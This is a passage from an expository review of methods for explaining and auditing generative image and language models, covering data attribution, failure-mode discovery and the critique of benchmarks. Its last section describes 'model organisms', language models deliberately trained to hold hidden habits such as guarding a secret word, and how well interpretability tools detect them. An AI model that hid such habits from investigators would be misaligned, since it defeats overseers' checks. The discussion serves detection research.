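In the first row, k-centre picks the middle of each cluster and k-dispersion picks the extremes. In the second row, both rules use one of the two places for the odd picture, which leaves one cluster without a prototype. Neither rule accounts for how common each kind of picture is. The counts matter because each cluster would still get one prototype even if 1,000 pictures had slants of 0 to 2 and only three had slants of 8 to 10. The choice also depends on how distance is measured, which may not match people's judgments of which pictures are similar.

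Prototypes can make a group look more uniform than it is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore add criticisms to show what the prototypes miss. Their method, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution is close to that of the data, then looks for places where the two still differ. It gives each item x the score

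w(x) = average similarity of x to all the items − average similarity of x to the prototypes

and favours items for which w(x) is furthest from zero. Suppose the prototypes are the pictures with slants of 1 and 9, and similarity is 1 for slants within two degrees of each other and 0 otherwise. The score is 3/7 − 1/2, or −0.07, for each of the six ordinary pictures, and 1/7 − 0, or 0.14, for the one at 30 degrees, which becomes the criticism. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues found that the combination helped people understand and reason about data. For the fisherman, a good criticism would be a run in which deleting "old" made him look older.

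### How PXGen sorts real images

Huang, Weng and Yang (2025), in *PXGen*, select examples according to how a generative model handles them. The method starts with anchors, which are real examples in the same format as the model's outputs. They need not come from the training data. For a VAE, it works as follows:

1. Feed each anchor to the encoder, which returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the latent code.
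2. Measure how far this distribution is from the standard bell curve that the model samples from when it generates. This is the internal criterion, the KL divergence, ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).
3. Decode the code and compare the reconstruction with the anchor. This is the external criterion, usually the mean squared error.
4. Generate a batch of pictures from the model and find the highest value of each criterion among them. Repeat this several times and use the average maximum as the threshold.
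5. Sort the anchors into four groups by whether each criterion is below its threshold.
6. Use k-centre or k-dispersion to choose a few anchors from each group to show.

| | Low reconstruction error | High reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Low KL divergence | Best represents what the model can generate | "Model delusion" |
| High KL divergence | "Aligned conception" | Least like what the model can generate |

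PXGen compares an anchor with its reconstruction, without perturbing anything. This shows how the model handles a picture that someone supplies, not what caused a picture that the model generated.

Taking the thresholds from the model's own pictures is sensible because adding more anchors doesn't change them. But the expected maximum rises with batch size. If a criterion followed a bell curve, it would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for a batch of 100 pictures and 3.2 for 1,000. Averaging over several batches makes the threshold steadier but doesn't remove this dependence, so someone who generated larger batches would class more anchors as typical. The 95th percentile would be a better choice.

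### Zeros, other digits and cars

In the first demonstration, Huang and colleagues trained a VAE on 4,000 handwritten zeros from the MNIST dataset. The anchors were about 54,000 images of the digits 1 to 9 and about 2,000 other zeros. Anchors with low KL divergence but high reconstruction error had reconstructions that looked like zeros. The model also reconstructed some anchors with high divergence accurately. Huang and colleagues interpret this second pattern as some agreement between the model's concepts of 0 and 1.

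The second demonstration used Soft-IntroVAE, a more advanced VAE, trained on 5,000 car pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The anchors were 300 test pictures from each category. Huang and colleagues describe the same two patterns.

To illustrate the patterns, they took the anchors in the lowest 5% on one criterion and arranged them by the other. This 5% cut-off depends on which anchors the user supplies, unlike the thresholds in step 4.

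Squared error also favours digits with few white pixels, such as 1, because even a bad reconstruction of them can have a low error. If a 1 had 50 white pixels out of 784 and an 8 had 120, an entirely black reconstruction would have an error of 0.06 for the 1 and 0.15 for the 8. This could explain part of the apparent affinity between 0 and 1, but not all of it, because Huang and colleagues' reconstructions do resemble the originals.

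### Does "model delusion" mean anything new?

Huang and colleagues describe anchors with low divergence and high error as cases in which the model wrongly believes it understands a concept. A simpler explanation is that the encoder may have passed on very little information, in which case we should expect a poor reconstruction. If the encoder returned μ = 0 and σ = 1 for a picture, for example, the divergence would be 0 and the code would contain no information about the picture. The decoder would then receive a random code and draw an ordinary image of a zero. Conversely, an unusual picture needs a more informative code to be reconstructed well, which tends to produce the high divergence and low error of "aligned conception".

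Sorting the anchors this way is still useful because it shows that a developer who relied on the divergence to detect unfamiliar pictures would miss the ones whose codes look normal. But the evidence shows only that the model reconstructs these pictures poorly, not that it holds a mistaken belief. One test would be to use pictures of clothing or random noise as anchors. If many of these also counted as "delusions", the label would have little to do with the model's concept of a digit.

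For the car pictures, the external criterion was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Huang and colleagues chose as a better measure of the difference between two complex pictures. But FID compares whole sets of pictures, using the mean m and covariance C of each set's features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A single picture has no spread, so setting both covariances to zero reduces FID to the squared distance between two lists of features. That distance can be a reasonable way to compare an anchor with its reconstruction, but it no longer measures what FID is designed to measure, so calling it FID is misleading. If each anchor were compared with a whole set of generated pictures, the covariance terms would be the same for every anchor, and the ranking would depend only on how close each anchor's features were to the average features of the generated pictures.

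Huang and colleagues also say that PXGen applies to GANs and diffusion models because it treats the model as a black box. Poché and colleagues define white-box methods as those that need the model's weights or gradients, and PXGen needs neither. But it does need the encoder's output, and a GAN has no encoder, so a user would first have to search for a starting vector that reproduces each anchor. In a standard diffusion model, the closest equivalent to encoding is adding noise until the picture disappears. This gives every picture almost the same distribution, so the divergence would be close to zero for all of them.

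Huang and colleagues developed PXGen partly because companies such as OpenAI and Google don't let outsiders observe training. But a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide latent codes either. PXGen therefore works without access to a model's training only if the model's encoder and decoder are accessible.

### VAE-TracIn and the search for influential images

A training image can be typical of what a model generates without having had much effect on it. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, look for effects. They define the influence of a training image x on a picture z as

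influence = loss on z after training without x − loss on z after training with x

The loss that a VAE minimises in training is a weighted sum of the KL divergence and the reconstruction error. If the influence is positive, x helped the model represent z and is called a proponent, while an x with negative influence is called an opponent.

To avoid retraining, their method, VAE-TracIn, estimates the influence from C saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

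VAE-TracIn(x, z) = Σ ∇loss(x; θ_c) · ∇loss(z; θ_c) for c = 1 to C

Here θ_c denotes the weights at checkpoint c. The gradient ∇loss measures how the loss on a picture changes as each weight changes. If the gradients for x and z point in similar directions, a training step that reduces the loss on x will also reduce it on z, so x gets a positive score. The encoder's code is random, so VAE-TracIn averages each gradient over several codes.

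As a check, Kong and Chaudhuri tested whether training images were the strongest proponents of themselves. This was true of at least 99% of the MNIST images they tested, but only about 60% of those from CIFAR-10. When they trained a separate model on each CIFAR-10 category, the average rose to 99.8%, so they suspect that the model for the full dataset was too poorly trained.

The results were harder to interpret for pictures outside the training set. On MNIST, about 82% of the strongest proponents showed the same digit as the picture, but so did about 40% of the strongest opponents, and only about 10% would be expected to match by chance. An opponent of a 2 was often another 2 in a very different style. On CIFAR-10, the strongest proponents tended to be very bright or high-contrast. Such images can influence many different pictures, so they may be little help in explaining why the model handles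 a particular picture well.

### Does PXGen find more representative images?

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by retraining. They trained a VAE on 5,923 images of the digit zero, used the same images as anchors, and kept only those with low divergence and low error. For VAE-TracIn, they averaged each training image's influence over 3,500 generated pictures and removed the same number of images, those with the lowest averages. They then trained a new model on each reduced dataset and compared its pictures with the original model's. FID is suitable here because the comparison is between sets of pictures.

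The model trained on PXGen's selection was closer to the original model. Huang and colleagues also report that PXGen was at least 100 times faster. This is plausible because PXGen needs only one pass through the model for each anchor, while VAE-TracIn needs gradients at every checkpoint.

This shows that PXGen's selection is a good summary of the training data, but not that it identifies the most influential images. PXGen ranks images within a group by adding their divergence and error, the same two terms as in the VAE's loss, so it mostly selects images that the model already handles well. Removing unusual zeros leaves a model that still draws ordinary ones. If a typical zero has hundreds of near-copies, it represents them well, but deleting it alone would change almost nothing. A useful control would be to discard the images furthest from the average zero, without using the model. If that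 worked just as well, we would learn little about the model from PXGen's selection.

### Making a model forget its own picture

More recent research tests how training images influence the output of diffusion models. Researchers generate a picture, remove the training images that a method ranks as most influential, retrain the model from scratch, and generate again from the same seed so that both pictures start from the same noise. This perturbs the training data, and therefore the weights.

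This works because a retrained model often generates nearly the same picture from the same seed. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) found that the pictures stayed very similar even after 40% of the training images were removed at random, as reported in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. Random removal can therefore serve as a control, and removing the images that a good method selects should change the picture much more. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same kind of test, removing 1,000 images for each of 60 generated pictures.

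Retraining is too slow to produce a ranking, though it can test one. Several methods instead make the model unlearn the generated picture and check which training images it then handles worse. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Attribution by Unlearning. It adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the generated picture while trying to preserve everything else, then scores each training image by how much its loss rises.

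This takes over two hours per picture with about 100,000 training images. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an improved version on 5,000 generated pictures and trained a fast image search to predict its rankings. They tested the methods on 110 other pictures by removing 4,000 training images for each one:

| How the images were chosen | Time per picture | Similarity of new picture to old (CLIP) |
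|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 0.785 |
| Gradients (D-TRAK) | 47 seconds | 0.644 |
| Visual similarity (DINO) | 12 milliseconds | 0.627 |
| Fast search | 19 milliseconds | 0.605 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.3 hours | 0.580 |

Lower similarity is better on this measure. The fast search retains most of the benefit of unlearning but scores only slightly better than ordinary visual similarity. Wang and colleagues also applied the search to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model would have taken too much compute, so they could check only whether the search predicted the slower method's rankings, not whether those rankings were right.

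Serrà and colleagues developed another unlearning method, MUCS. It continues to train on the real data while unlearning the generated picture, and stops once the model handles that picture about as badly as an untrained model would. The score for each training image is the average of

(L₂ − L₁) / (|L₂| + |L₁| + a small constant)

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses on that image before and after unlearning. Dividing by the size of the losses prevents images with unusually high losses from dominating. Each pair of losses uses the same random noise, and the same 100 noise samples serve for every training image.

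They tested the methods by removing the top 2% of training images for each of 20 pictures, then retraining, and did this six times. The scores below are the probability that a picture changes more after this removal than after random removal, so 0.5 is chance. They are averages over four measures of similarity:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench10 (paintings) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
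| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| Gradients (DAS) | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Visual similarity (CLIP) | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Attribution by Unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

Using different noise for the losses reduced MUCS's score on COCO by 19%, more than any other change tested. This is good evidence that same-noise comparisons help, because the rest of the method stayed the same. One weakness of the test is that each retrained model lacks the images chosen for all 20 pictures, so a picture may change because of images removed for a different picture.

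Attribution by Unlearning did little better than chance in Serrà and colleagues' tests, although it clearly beat random removal in Wang and colleagues' table, where its improved version was the best method. Serrà and colleagues used their own implementation and different models, and they suggest that the method's settings are hard to choose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fast search has the same failures as the method it imitates, so it may be less reliable on other models.

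### Removing whole groups and single features

It is often more useful to ask how a whole group of training pictures, such as all those in one artistic style, affects the output. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) make a model unlearn each group in turn and score the group by how much this reduces a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to a generated picture. They can do the unlearning in advance and reuse the resulting models for every generated picture.

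They compared the results with those from models retrained without each group. On CIFAR-10, GUDA identified the most influential of ten categories for 72.7% of 2,048 pictures. It took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. Adding up DAS's scores for individual images reached 71.6%, only about 23 fewer pictures, and visual similarity reached 66.2%. With 16 artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, GUDA was right 45.6% of the time, visual similarity 33.8% and Attribution by Unlearning 4.7%. Chance would give about 6%. In this test, retraining meant fine-tuning Stable Diffusion again without one style's pictures. The model may already have learned similar styles from its original training data, and the test doesn't measure the influence of that data.

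*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* looks for the training images behind one feature of a generated picture, such as its colour. The method gives the model the same noisy picture under two conditions that differ only in that feature, records how the model's internal values differ at several denoising steps, and looks for training images that produce a similar pattern. In one test, a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles generated red triangles. For shape, 92% of the ten highest-ranked images were triangles, and for colour, 94% were red. D-TRAK, which gives a single ranking for the whole picture, found images of the right colour almost every time but of the right shape only 1% of the time.

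The method finds red images for a red triangle, which shows that it can separate colour from shape, but not that those images made the triangle red. The researchers also retrained the model without highly ranked paintings, which changed it more than removing random ones did. This is better evidence of influence, but on the model as a whole rather than on the colour or style of a particular picture.

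Some disagreement between methods would remain even if they made no errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, studied a simple image classifier for which they could calculate influence very accurately. Ranking training images by the effect of removing them gave different results from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking after one training step was almost unrelated to an estimate of the ranking after full retraining. The same choices arise with generators, so two methods can select different training images for the same picture even when each correctly measures the effect of the change it uses.

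## Finding what a model leaves out or gets wrong

A contrast pair can also start from a failure. A small change that makes the failure appear or disappear helps to locate the problem. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, found that Stable Diffusion v2.1 usually draws both animals for "A photo of a cat and fish". When they replaced "and" with "fighting", 97% of the images had no cat. The model apparently took "fighting fish" as the name of a species, a mistake that Stable Diffusion v1.5 did not make.

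Stable Diffusion can obviously draw cats, so what fails here is the combination. Other failures are different. A model may be unable to produce something at all, or may produce it only some of the time. Here are invented figures for how often a net appears in 100 pictures:

| The model | Prompt asks only for a net | Prompt also asks for a fisherman and a pier |
|---|---|---|
| cannot draw nets | 0 | 0 |
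| draws nets unreliably | 50 | 48 |
| draws nets alone but loses them in combination | 98 | 40 |

A single picture without a net is consistent with every row of the table. Even 20 consecutive failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, so a few failures are not enough to show that the model cannot draw a net.

The training data may explain some of these differences. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that diffusion models succeed on more than 80% of tasks with a single object but perform poorly on tasks with several. It distinguishes between concepts that appeared in the training data but were not learned reliably and known concepts that never appeared there together.

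### Counting the objects that are missing

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, developed a two-step method for finding content that a generator omits. A segmentation model labels every pixel of 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones with one of 336 kinds of object. For each set, the program calculates the average area of each kind of object, μ, and how the areas vary together, Σ. The Fréchet segmentation distance (FSD) between the two sets uses the same formula as FID, with μ and Σ in place of the mean and covariance of a network's features. The advantage is that each number in μ belongs to a named object, so we can see which objects are responsible for a large distance. For bedrooms, the results were:

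| Pictures compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.6 |

The last row shows how much distance to expect by chance. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got these about right but generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because this model underrepresented people more than fountains, which are less common in the training photographs.

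These counts show that the generators drew some people, but too few. The average area would also fall if the generators drew people smaller, or so badly that the segmentation model didn't recognise them.

Average areas can also look right when a model's output is badly wrong. Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023), in *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, grouped pictures from two GANs by visual similarity and looked for groups from only one model. They found 100 virtually identical pictures from BigGAN-deep, spanning two categories, "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". The older BigGAN produced varied pictures for both. This difference might not show up in a chart of average areas, since 100 copies of one keyboard may have the right average keyboard area. The Σ terms in the FSD are more likely to detect it.

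A list of 336 objects also limits what the method can find. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the list with 32,000 concepts that a sparse autoencoder learned from images. They took 10,000 photographs with captions, had four diffusion models draw a new picture from each caption, and gave each concept k the score

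δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real ones)

where σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and they count a concept as suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while palm trees and wood textures were exaggerated. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 were strongly correlated (0.82), but those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two other models, PixArt and Kandinsky, were much less so (0.41 and 0.46). Many gaps therefore seem to belong to a particular family of models.

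Bohacek and colleagues overstate their findings when they claim in a heading that image models cannot produce unseen concepts. Their scores measure how often a concept appears in images generated from captions, and a caption may not mention everything in the photograph, such as a bird feeder. They acknowledge that vague captions account for some of the differences. Common concepts also meet the threshold for suppression more easily. A score below 0.1 requires average activation to fall by about 2.2, so a concept whose average starts below 2.2 could vanish without counting as suppressed.

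### Reconstructing a photograph from one layer

Because object counts don't identify specific pictures in which an object should have appeared, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the neglected objects and looked for the closest picture the generator could make to each one. They then compared each photograph with its reconstruction. Anything missing from the reconstruction may be something the generator can't draw.

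Searching for the starting vector z whose picture G(z) is closest to the photograph had worked for small GANs. In Progressive GAN, which has 15 layers, the search easily gets stuck on a vector that is better than its neighbours but still poor. Earlier methods couldn't recover even pictures that the generator had made, so if a person was missing from the reconstruction of a photograph, nobody could tell whether the generator couldn't produce the person or the search had failed to find the right vector.

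Bau and colleagues made the problem easier by splitting the generator in two. The early layers turn z into a set of internal values r, and the later layers, G_f, turn r into a picture. Every picture that the whole generator can make is also a picture that G_f can make from some r. If no r gives a picture with the person in it, then no z does either. Their procedure, layer inversion, searches for r:

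1. For each layer, train a small network to recover the layer's input from its output.
2. Join these networks together and train the result further, which gives an encoder E for the whole generator.
3. Use E to get a first guess, z₀ = E(x), for the photograph x.
4. Run z₀ through the early layers, adding a small adjustment δᵢ at each one, and choose the adjustments that minimise ℓ(x, G_f(r)) + λ Σ‖δᵢ‖².
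5. Compare the reconstruction G_f(r) with the photograph, using the segmentation model.

In step 4, ℓ combines the pixel error with a difference in network features, and λ penalises large adjustments. When tested on 100 pictures made by the generator itself, the full procedure recovered both the internal values and the pixels with over 99% accuracy.

The reconstructions of church photographs left out large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence, and those of bedrooms left out people and several kinds of furniture. They showed the scenes without these objects rather than with blurred or misshapen versions of them, which makes it less likely that the low counts came from people the segmentation model had failed to recognise.

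When given photographs of other subjects, the bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and the church generator made indoor scenes look like outdoor ones.

When we work with a single layer, G_f can produce pictures from values of r that the early layers never output, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the whole generator could have made the picture. Proving that requires a z that generates the picture. Bau and colleagues suggest also using the weaker methods that search for z, because the generator can make any picture they find.

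### When the search fails instead of the generator

Testing the procedure on generated pictures was an excellent control, but it doesn't show that the procedure works on photographs. The encoder learned from generated pictures, so its first guess is probably much worse for photographs, and the search may fail when it starts from a bad guess.

The penalty on adjustments causes another problem. The argument about G_f requires that no value of r would generate the person, but the penalty keeps the search fairly close to its first guess. A weaker penalty would widen the search, but it might find values that the early layers could never produce. Also, a person who fills 2% of a photograph contributes little to the total error, so the search may end at a value of r that matches the building well but not the person.

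We can test for these problems by running the search again from other guesses, for longer, or with a weaker penalty. If the person reappears, the original failure came at least partly from the search. We can also reconstruct generated pictures that contain people of a similar size. If those people vanish too, the procedure loses people that the generator can draw.

Assogba and colleagues studied PULSE, a program that enlarges a small photograph of a face by searching StyleGAN2 for a sharp face that matches it. They doubled the number of search steps from 100 to 200 because this gave results for substantially more photographs. StyleGAN2 was the same in both cases, so the search was clearly at fault for the failures that the extra steps fixed. Even after 200 steps, PULSE had found nothing for 7,908 of 30,000 photographs.

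Yet the failures followed patterns, including groups of people with hats, sunglasses, face paint, or a hand or microphone in front of the face. In a separate test, another StyleGAN2 model generated 60,000 faces without any search, and it also had trouble with face paint, hands and microphones. When free generation and reconstruction fail on the same content, the generator is the more likely cause. PXGen's poor reconstructions need a similar check, since its encoder may have discarded information the decoder needed.

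### Starting noise that distorts the picture

Besides testing prompts, Liu and colleagues searched for starting noise that makes a diffusion model fail on a simple prompt such as "A photo of a cat". They started with ordinary noise and changed each number in it by at most 1 to lower the score that a group of image classifiers gave the resulting image for "cat".

The search follows the gradient of this score, but the gradient nearly vanishes over the many steps of a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues therefore added a temporary shortcut from the adjustment to a later step and removed it before generating the final picture.

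A search like this can fool the classifiers without harming the picture, as with the contradiction classifier in CELL, so Liu and colleagues had people check the results. For Stable Diffusion v2.1, the classifiers counted every search as a success. People confirmed 80.7% of these successes, compared with 12.5% for a standard attack. Of the noise the new method found, 12.7% failed statistical tests for ordinary random noise, compared with 75.0% for the standard attack.

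Some of the noise gave pictures of the usual background with no cat, and some gave badly distorted pictures. Liu and colleagues started from noise that gave a distorted picture and widened the range of each number in it until the noise became abnormal or the model stopped failing. Everything they sampled inside the resulting region gave a similar distorted picture, even with different prompts, so the distortion comes more from the noise and the model than from the wording of the prompt.

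Liu and colleagues conclude that the model could enter such a region by chance, because its probability is not zero. This is true but not very informative, because the probability could still be tiny. Stable Diffusion's starting noise contains at least 16,384 numbers. If each number had a 99% chance of falling within a region's range, the chance of landing inside the region would be 0.99¹⁶³⁸⁴, or less than one in 10⁷¹. How often users get bad pictures depends on the total probability of all the bad regions. Liu and colleagues say that random sampling also produces distorted pictures, but they don't give a rate. They do report how often randomly sampled pictures lacked the requested object. For five objects that their search had identified as fragile, the rate was 2.7% for Stable Diffusion v2.1, 9.2% for v1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE, an older model.

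All the models in this study date from 2023 or earlier. The regions depend on a model's weights and on how it uses noise, so we can't tell from these results whether current models have similar ones. Outsiders can repeat the search on models with public weights, but not on a service that hides its starting noise.

### Simplifying a request until the failure disappears

Tests of newer image models often use complicated requests. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bench*, study requests that refer to several pictures, such as a car from one picture beside a cup with the pattern of a dress from another. They divide the work into four operations:

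- Anchor keeps a particular person or object recognisable.
- Disentangle extracts one attribute, such as the pattern, without the rest of the dress.
- Apply puts the attribute on the right object.
- Compose arranges everything in one scene.

The benchmark has about 1,600 requests, each with one to eight pieces of referenced content. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers yes-or-no questions about each result. The scores are averages, and 1 is perfect:

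| Model | Anchor | Disentangle | Apply | Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 0.754 | 0.926 |
| Nano Banana | 0.765 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.898 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.772 | 0.738 | 0.799 | 0.910 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.749 | 0.715 | 0.787 | 0.921 |
| Emu3.5 | 0.659 | 0.498 | 0.543 | 0.787 |
| FireRed Image Edit 1.1 | 0.635 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.722 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 0.601 | 0.410 | 0.374 | 0.778 |
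| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 0.521 | 0.376 | 0.328 | 0.763 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.564 | 0.372 | 0.320 | 0.707 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these models find it harder to extract and apply attributes than to compose a scene. Their comparison between models is sound, but their comparison between operations depends on the questions used to test each one. Some of the Compose questions ask only whether the scene is physically plausible or whether anything appears twice, and a picture that used none of the references could pass those.

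These scores don't show why a request failed, so Wang and colleagues also build a diagnostic tree. The full request is the root, and each branch leads to a simpler version. The program applies four rules:

1. Remove references that affect the whole picture, such as its style.
2. Split a scene with several referenced subjects into versions that keep only one.
3. Replace a referenced relationship between subjects with a description in words.
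4. Remove the attributes added to a subject.

The program usually replaces a removed reference with a description in words, so the scene may still include a second animal, but not the particular one from a picture. The model generates an image for every version. If a requirement fails at the root, the program finds the first version that meets it and attributes the failure to whatever was removed at that step.

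In one example, GPT-Image-1.5 had to draw a horse with a head shaped like a chess piece and a bear in a particular hat. The full request produced an ordinary horse's head and a hat of the wrong colour. Simpler versions of the request didn't produce the chess-piece head either, so the other requirements weren't the cause. GPT-Image-1.5 apparently couldn't draw such a head, or could do so only rarely.

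The results for the bear were less consistent. The hat became much more accurate once the program removed the reference for the whole picture, but the bear disappeared when the program also split the scene. In a still simpler version, the bear was back with an accurate hat. The rule would attribute the failure to the reference that the program removed first, although the model failed again with fewer requirements. Wang and colleagues sensibly describe this as unstable behaviour.

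Simplifying a request can also remove something helpful. In another example, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 changed a vintage car's appearance when the car was the only referenced subject, but preserved it when the request also included a reference for the woman interacting with the car.

Wang and colleagues built trees for 200 requests to Emu3.5. The figures are percentages of all the requirements:

| Outcome | Share |
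|---|---|
| Passed throughout | 33.7 |
| Failed throughout | 9.8 |
| First passed after splitting the scene | 38.5 |
| First passed after removing a whole-picture reference | 13.7 |
| First passed after simplifying a relationship or attribute | 4.4 |

Of the requirements that failed in the full request, 58% first passed when the program split the scene. This suggests that Emu3.5 can reproduce many subjects individually but not when they are combined in one scene. The high scores for Compose are consistent with this, because a scene can be well arranged even if the people in it no longer resemble their references.

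The table has no row for content that the model draws unreliably, which could distort the result. Suppose a model gets a hat right 60% of the time, however simple the request. If it fails on the full request at the root, the chance that it succeeds on at least one of three simpler versions is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. The tree would then point to something that had no effect as the cause of the failure. Generating several pictures of each version, including the full request, would help distinguish chance from a real effect of simplifying.

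Wang and colleagues report that people who inspected the trees agreed with the program on where the failures were 82.6% of the time. Both judged the same pictures, so this is a check on the program's judgement, not on whether new pictures would give the same answer. The researchers also show that the share of requirements that have passed at least once rises as the requests get simpler. This is only weak evidence that simplifying helps, because a later failure doesn't cancel an earlier success and so the share can't fall.

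### Adding and removing requirements in text and code

With text, a program can check many requirements exactly. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 requirements, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. With eight requirements, the models met all of them only 5.7% of the time.

A low figure like this doesn't by itself show that requirements interfere with each other. A model that met each of eight requirements 90% of the time, independently, would meet all eight only 43% of the time. Better evidence of interference is that the success rate for each requirement fell from about 71% when it was given alone to 41% when it was one of eight. This drop doesn't seem to come from particular pairs of requirements clashing, because failures within a response were almost independent. The weak correlations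 that remained came mostly from shared features. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every requirement that depends on the sentence count.

*VCIFBench* (2026), which tests how well models follow instructions about videos, describes a similar chain of failures. When the instructions depend on what the video shows and the model follows the wrong branch, it often fails the later requirements too. Counting each failure as a separate weakness would be a mistake, because correcting the first error might fix them all.

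To locate a failure, we need to change the requirements of one request. Zhou and colleagues did this for refusals with delta debugging, which removes parts of a prompt. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, add requirements instead. They start with a task that a model has solved and extract requirements that its answer already meets, such as its length, a keyword or the method it used. Then they add these requirements to the prompt and run the model again. Because the model has already solved the task while meeting these requirements, a new failure can't mean that the task is beyond it.

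For their main score, Qi and colleagues add five requirements at once, one of each type. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 92.6% of the programming tasks it had solved without them, but GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8%, despite scoring 90.9% on a standard test of following instructions. Seven of the 21 models fell below 60% on programming. They also varied the number of requirements and found that the first few caused most of the decline. To find the cause of a particular failure, a user could add the five requirements one at a time and see which one breaks the program.

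Some of the loss has nothing to do with the requirements. Qi and colleagues selected tasks that each model had solved once, and some of those successes were probably lucky. As a control, they rewrote mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with requirements, without adding any. This table gives the percentage that the models still solved:

| Model | Longer wording | Five requirements added |
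|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 92.6 | 87.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 |

For four of the six models, more than half of the loss also occurred with the longer wording. The requirements did extra harm in every case, but a reader who saw only the last column would overestimate that harm. Losses on programming were often much larger, and the same control would be worth running there.

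Generated code can also fail because of how the requirement is worded. Most programs that repair generated code assume that the specification was clear and the model misapplied it. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) points out that the specification may have led the model to an interpretation the developer did not intend, and repairs the code by rewording it. If the new code passes the same tests, and code from repeated runs with the old wording does not, the model was already able to write the program.

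## Testing whether these explanations can be trusted

Repeating an experiment catches some mistaken explanations, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should allow for variation between runs. But an explanation can be wrong in the same way on every run, and to catch that we need independent evidence of what caused the output.

### Planting a cause and looking for it

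The most direct test is to build a known cause into a network and see whether a method finds it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make such a network. Researchers can translate a simple program into the network's weights, so that it runs exactly that program, or they can train a conventional network to compute its answers in a predetermined way. Researchers can also train a finished language model to have a hidden habit, such as keeping a particular word secret. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories.

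An even simpler test is to plant a cue in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B with the cue and C without it, the cue changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Habits planted in a model to test explanation methods may be unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained habits into language models in several ways, then looked for them with four methods that read or alter a model's internal values. Success depended strongly on the habit, the model's architecture, the training objective and how the researchers had generated the training data. Large differences remained after they controlled for how strongly each model showed its habit. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers integrated them into training, which is more realistic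 than adding them afterwards.

The training can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism should stay about as capable as the model it came from, because we can learn little about normal models from a damaged one. For at least five earlier studies, it found no report of whether the models had kept their general chat ability.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of tools on ordinary model behaviour. All three had helped investigators uncover planted habits, but none helped with ordinary behaviour. The researchers suggest that a planted habit stands out because it is out of place. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, that word is active inside it even when the conversation is unrelated, so an investigator can look for the word that doesn't fit. An ordinary mistake usually comes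 from something in the prompt that looks no more suspicious than the rest.

Nobody has run even the easy version of this test on the prompt-based methods. Luss, Goethals, Dehghani and their colleagues all evaluated their methods on ordinary models, where the true causes of the outputs are unknown. Researchers could easily train a model to write sad stories whenever the prompt mentions a harbour, and then run PCE-1 on it. The search should return "harbour" and little else. Keeping other explanations out may be the harder requirement, since PCE-1 found about five explanations per toxic prompt when it was run on Llama.

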